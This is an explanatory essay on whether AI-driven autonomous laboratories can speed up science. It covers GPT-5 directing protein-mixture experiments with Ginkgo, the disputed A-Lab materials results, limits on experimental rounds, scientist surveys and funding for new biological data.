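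The best-documented example of a language model directing a laboratory comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories. They used GPT-5 to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. This process combines lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, with salts, amino acids, an energy source and DNA that encodes the desired protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed the mixtures and robots put them into plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four wells for each. About 20 hours later, an instrument measured how much of a green fluorescent protein each well contained.

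After six rounds in six months, the best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 benchmark another group published in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the six rounds tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give those totals for the whole campaign, but 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds.

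People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested. When identical wells gave very different results in the first round, they changed the chemical stocks so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also improved the lysate and the DNA. The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes.

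The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving.

| Change from the benchmark | Cost per gram after the change |
|---|---|
| None | $698 |
| Less lysate and DNA | About $560 |
| Cheaper reagents | About $535 |
| Higher yield | $422 |

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the benchmark's cost. The robots normally added fixed amounts of both, smaller than in the benchmark, so about half of the saving in this breakdown came from a change that GPT-5 did not choose. But the yield rose by 27 per cent, even though a mixture with less lysate would probably make less protein unless something else improved.

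It is hard to say how much of that was due to GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the team gave the model a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the benchmark paper, and introduced the better lysate and DNA. Because the team made these changes all at once, their effects cannot be separated. The results also don't include a run in which a conventional optimisation program controlled the same robots. There is some evidence that GPT-5 reasoned well about the chemistry, though. Before it saw the benchmark paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients the benchmark depended on.

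The recipe may also be less useful elsewhere. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them. OpenAI accepts that it still has to show that the method works on other proteins.

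### The A-Lab's new materials

Making a material is of little use to science unless someone can identify it. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported in Nature that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from X-ray patterns, which depend on how a crystal's atoms are arranged.

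Chemists from Princeton University and University College London re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They objected, among other things, that the predicted compounds had two metals in separate, regular positions, while in many known compounds the same metals share positions at random. The two arrangements can produce almost identical X-ray patterns. By Bayes' rule, a pattern that fits both barely changes the odds that a sample is a new compound rather than a known one, however many samples the robots make. Nature later corrected the paper, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

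Sisson reports that by June 2026 the A-Lab was running experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. It also made and tested battery materials. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample could still stop the robots overnight, and a graduate student would get an alert and try to fix the fault from bed.

Other laboratories have automated the whole experimental cycle for narrower tasks. Ding describes Clio, which mixes battery electrolytes, measures their physical properties and uses the results to plan the next mixtures, and SAMPLE, which does much the same with proteins. These systems improve a property that an instrument can measure quickly, so their success is better evidence that AI can refine a known kind of material than that it can discover a new one.

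### How many rounds fit into ten years

Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative. If each round of testing depends on the result of the one before, the length of a test limits how many rounds fit into ten years.

| Test | Length | Successive rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computer calculation on one molecule | 6.5 minutes | About 800,000 |
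| Ginkgo's protein mixtures | 20 hours | About 4,400 |
| A one-week experiment on cells | 1 week | About 520 |
| A six-month experiment on mice | 6 months | 20 |
| A three-year clinical trial | 3 years | 3 |

The first row uses the median time per molecule from *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes an AI agent that searched for molecules by calculation alone. The agent attempted 44 evaluations in about seven hours, for $13 in model fees, but an operator sent it 24 messages.

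Most laboratories are far below the ceiling. About 220 incubations of 20 hours would fit into six months, but the Ginkgo project completed six rounds. Preparation, repairs and analysis took up most of the time, and better AI and robots could shorten all three. Other delays arise outside the laboratory. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months. A team that needed a new grant for each round would complete at most ten rounds in ten years, even if the experiments took no time.

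Running more tests in parallel makes each round of experiments larger but doesn't add rounds. Suppose a laboratory improves an enzyme by testing 1,000 random changes in each round and keeping the best. If the effects of the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, each round improves the enzyme by 3.24 standard deviations on average. Testing a million changes per round raises that to 4.86.

| Changes tested in each round | Total gain after 3 rounds | Total gain after 520 rounds |
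|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 1,685 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.6 | 2,527 |

Using a thousand times as many robots would increase the gain by half, while replacing a three-year test with a one-week test would multiply it by more than 170. In practice, each round would add less as the enzyme improved, so the total gain from 520 rounds would be somewhat smaller.

Running many tests at once helps much more when researchers can list all the possibilities in advance. With 1,000 tests in each round, the chemist could find her salt limit among a billion ranges in three rounds. But doctors could not have tested a second drug against a tumour's resistance to the first until they knew what form that resistance would take.

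### A backlog of untested ideas

In a survey of over 600 scientists, respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. The survey was part of *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that also drew on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised models.

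Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of the study's respondents, and 30 per cent of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named physical experiments and data collection as the main limit on progress. This was the most common answer, though 76 per cent of all respondents named some other limit. About 41 per cent said they had more untested hypotheses than before. These figures are based on scientists' own impressions.

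The backlog of untested hypotheses is also weaker evidence for the data argument than it looks. Suppose AI gives a laboratory 100 ideas a month, of which ten are good, and the laboratory can test only ten. It would find one good idea a month on average if it chose at random, but all ten if a better AI system ranked the ideas perfectly. The backlog may therefore mean that AI is better at producing ideas than at judging them.

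### Fields that automation may leave behind

Robots do best with liquids, powders and standard plates. Sina reports that automation is concentrated in fairly standardised chemistry and becomes much harder with complex organisms. For similar reasons, Jacob Kimmel doubted that robots would soon take over most bench work in biology. AI models also struggle to plan the work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether they could design pieces of DNA and write the laboratory steps for copying them. None of the models passed half of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 31 per cent at its highest effort setting.

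Automation could therefore widen the gap between fields. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science. According to Sina, nearly half of the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI was pushing them towards incremental projects with plenty of data and easily checked answers. Fewer than 30 per cent said it made them more willing to attempt risky, unfamiliar problems. Robots that make many similar mixtures would not produce diverse data. *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI across the sciences, stresses the need for data that are both diverse and trustworthy.

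Automated laboratories could, however, reduce the shortage of data on failed experiments, since software can record every run. Ding cites a model trained on old laboratory records, including failures, to recommend conditions for growing crystals. Its recommendations worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that people chose, so they failed half as often. Without a model trained only on the successes for comparison, it is unclear how much the failures contributed. Ding also describes a search of about 22,000 old records from mass spectrometers, which weigh molecules. The search found unrecognised reactions, some of which later experiments confirmed. A common format for records would not help outsiders, though, if the companies that own the laboratories kept the records private.

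### Instruments that can follow a living cell

Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building models of how human cells age, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that the most important experiments in biology are impossible at any budget. Plesa's first example is a white blood cell that chases bacteria by sensing where they are, moving and correcting its course. To understand or steer the cell, a biologist would want measurements that are fast, cover thousands of molecules and leave it alive, but Plesa writes that current tools offer only two of the three. Biologists can make three or four proteins glow and watch them in a living cell, or they can read thousands of genes, which kills the cell.

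Measuring a different group of cells at each moment does not solve the problem. Suppose half the cells in a dish switch on a gene after two hours and the other half after six. At four hours, the average measurement would show the gene as half active, although it is on in half the cells and off in the other half. Measuring the cells one by one would show the two groups, but not whether the inactive cells were about to switch on the gene or never would.

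Plesa takes as a model for a better approach the voltage clamp, an instrument that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to explain nerve impulses in 1952. It measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and supplies just enough current to hold it at a chosen level. The current shows how many channels in the membrane are open. From these measurements, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote equations that still predict nerve impulses.

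Despite its title, the essay supports the data argument, because it says biology lacks a kind of measurement that nobody can yet make. But it may overstate how much a biologist has to measure. The voltage clamp controls one quantity, and an insulin pump can keep a diabetic's blood sugar near its target by tracking little besides that. Ginkgo, the A-Lab and Molecule.one used existing types of instrument, so their results do not show whether AI could invent the new types Plesa wants, as Amodei's virtual biologist would have to do.

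### Trial and error without understanding

*AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) argues the opposite, that biologists can succeed without understanding cells. The title comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that AI had advanced most when researchers relied on more computing power instead of building in their own knowledge. Albergotti expects the same in biology, with cloud laboratories and dexterous humanoid robots repeating experiments around the clock until something works. He writes that drugs found by brute-force analysis are about to reach the market, but names none.

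The Ginkgo study gives this view some support. The robots found good mixtures by testing thousands, and GPT-5's explanations of why they worked came later and still need checking. But trial and error requires many quick trials and a reliable measure of success. If one attempt in 10,000 works, testing 29,527 mixtures should produce about three successes, while a laboratory running ten animal studies a year would wait about 1,000 years for its first.

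Understanding improves those odds. If a good theory raised the success rate to one in 100, it would help as much as having 100 times as many robots. *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin?* similarly argues that good ideas would remain the bottleneck even in autonomous laboratories.

### Paying for measurements

Governments and philanthropists are now paying for data that companies have had little reason to collect. Ding gives two examples of well-organised efforts. One project made about 776,000 measurements of protein stability, all under the same conditions. Another, Ribonanza, used chemicals to probe the shapes of about two million RNA sequences. Chemical probing reveals much less than full RNA structures, which are scarce in the Protein Data Bank, but Ribonanza shows how quickly a shortage can ease once somebody finds a cheap enough measurement.

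Sina reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design it, and robots will make and test it. The laboratory plans to characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant covers everything, each protein will cost about $67, a tiny fraction of the cost of measuring a protein's structure.

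In November 2025, the US Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission, a broader effort to connect federal datasets, supercomputers and robotic laboratories. The Deep View reports that the national laboratories involved are among the early partners in Gemini for Science, a set of Google tools for researchers.

Biohub has committed $500 million to its Virtual Biology Initiative, which is meant to produce open data for models of human cells. Carr expects the collection that Biohub shares with other institutions to grow to billions of cells. That may still be fewer than the 20 billion cells needed to test every pair of genes in one type of cell. Biohub's priorities are the diversity of cells, the effects of disturbing them, and images of how cells and tissues change over time. The images would provide some of what Plesa wants, though they would show far fewer molecules than RNA sequencing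 does.
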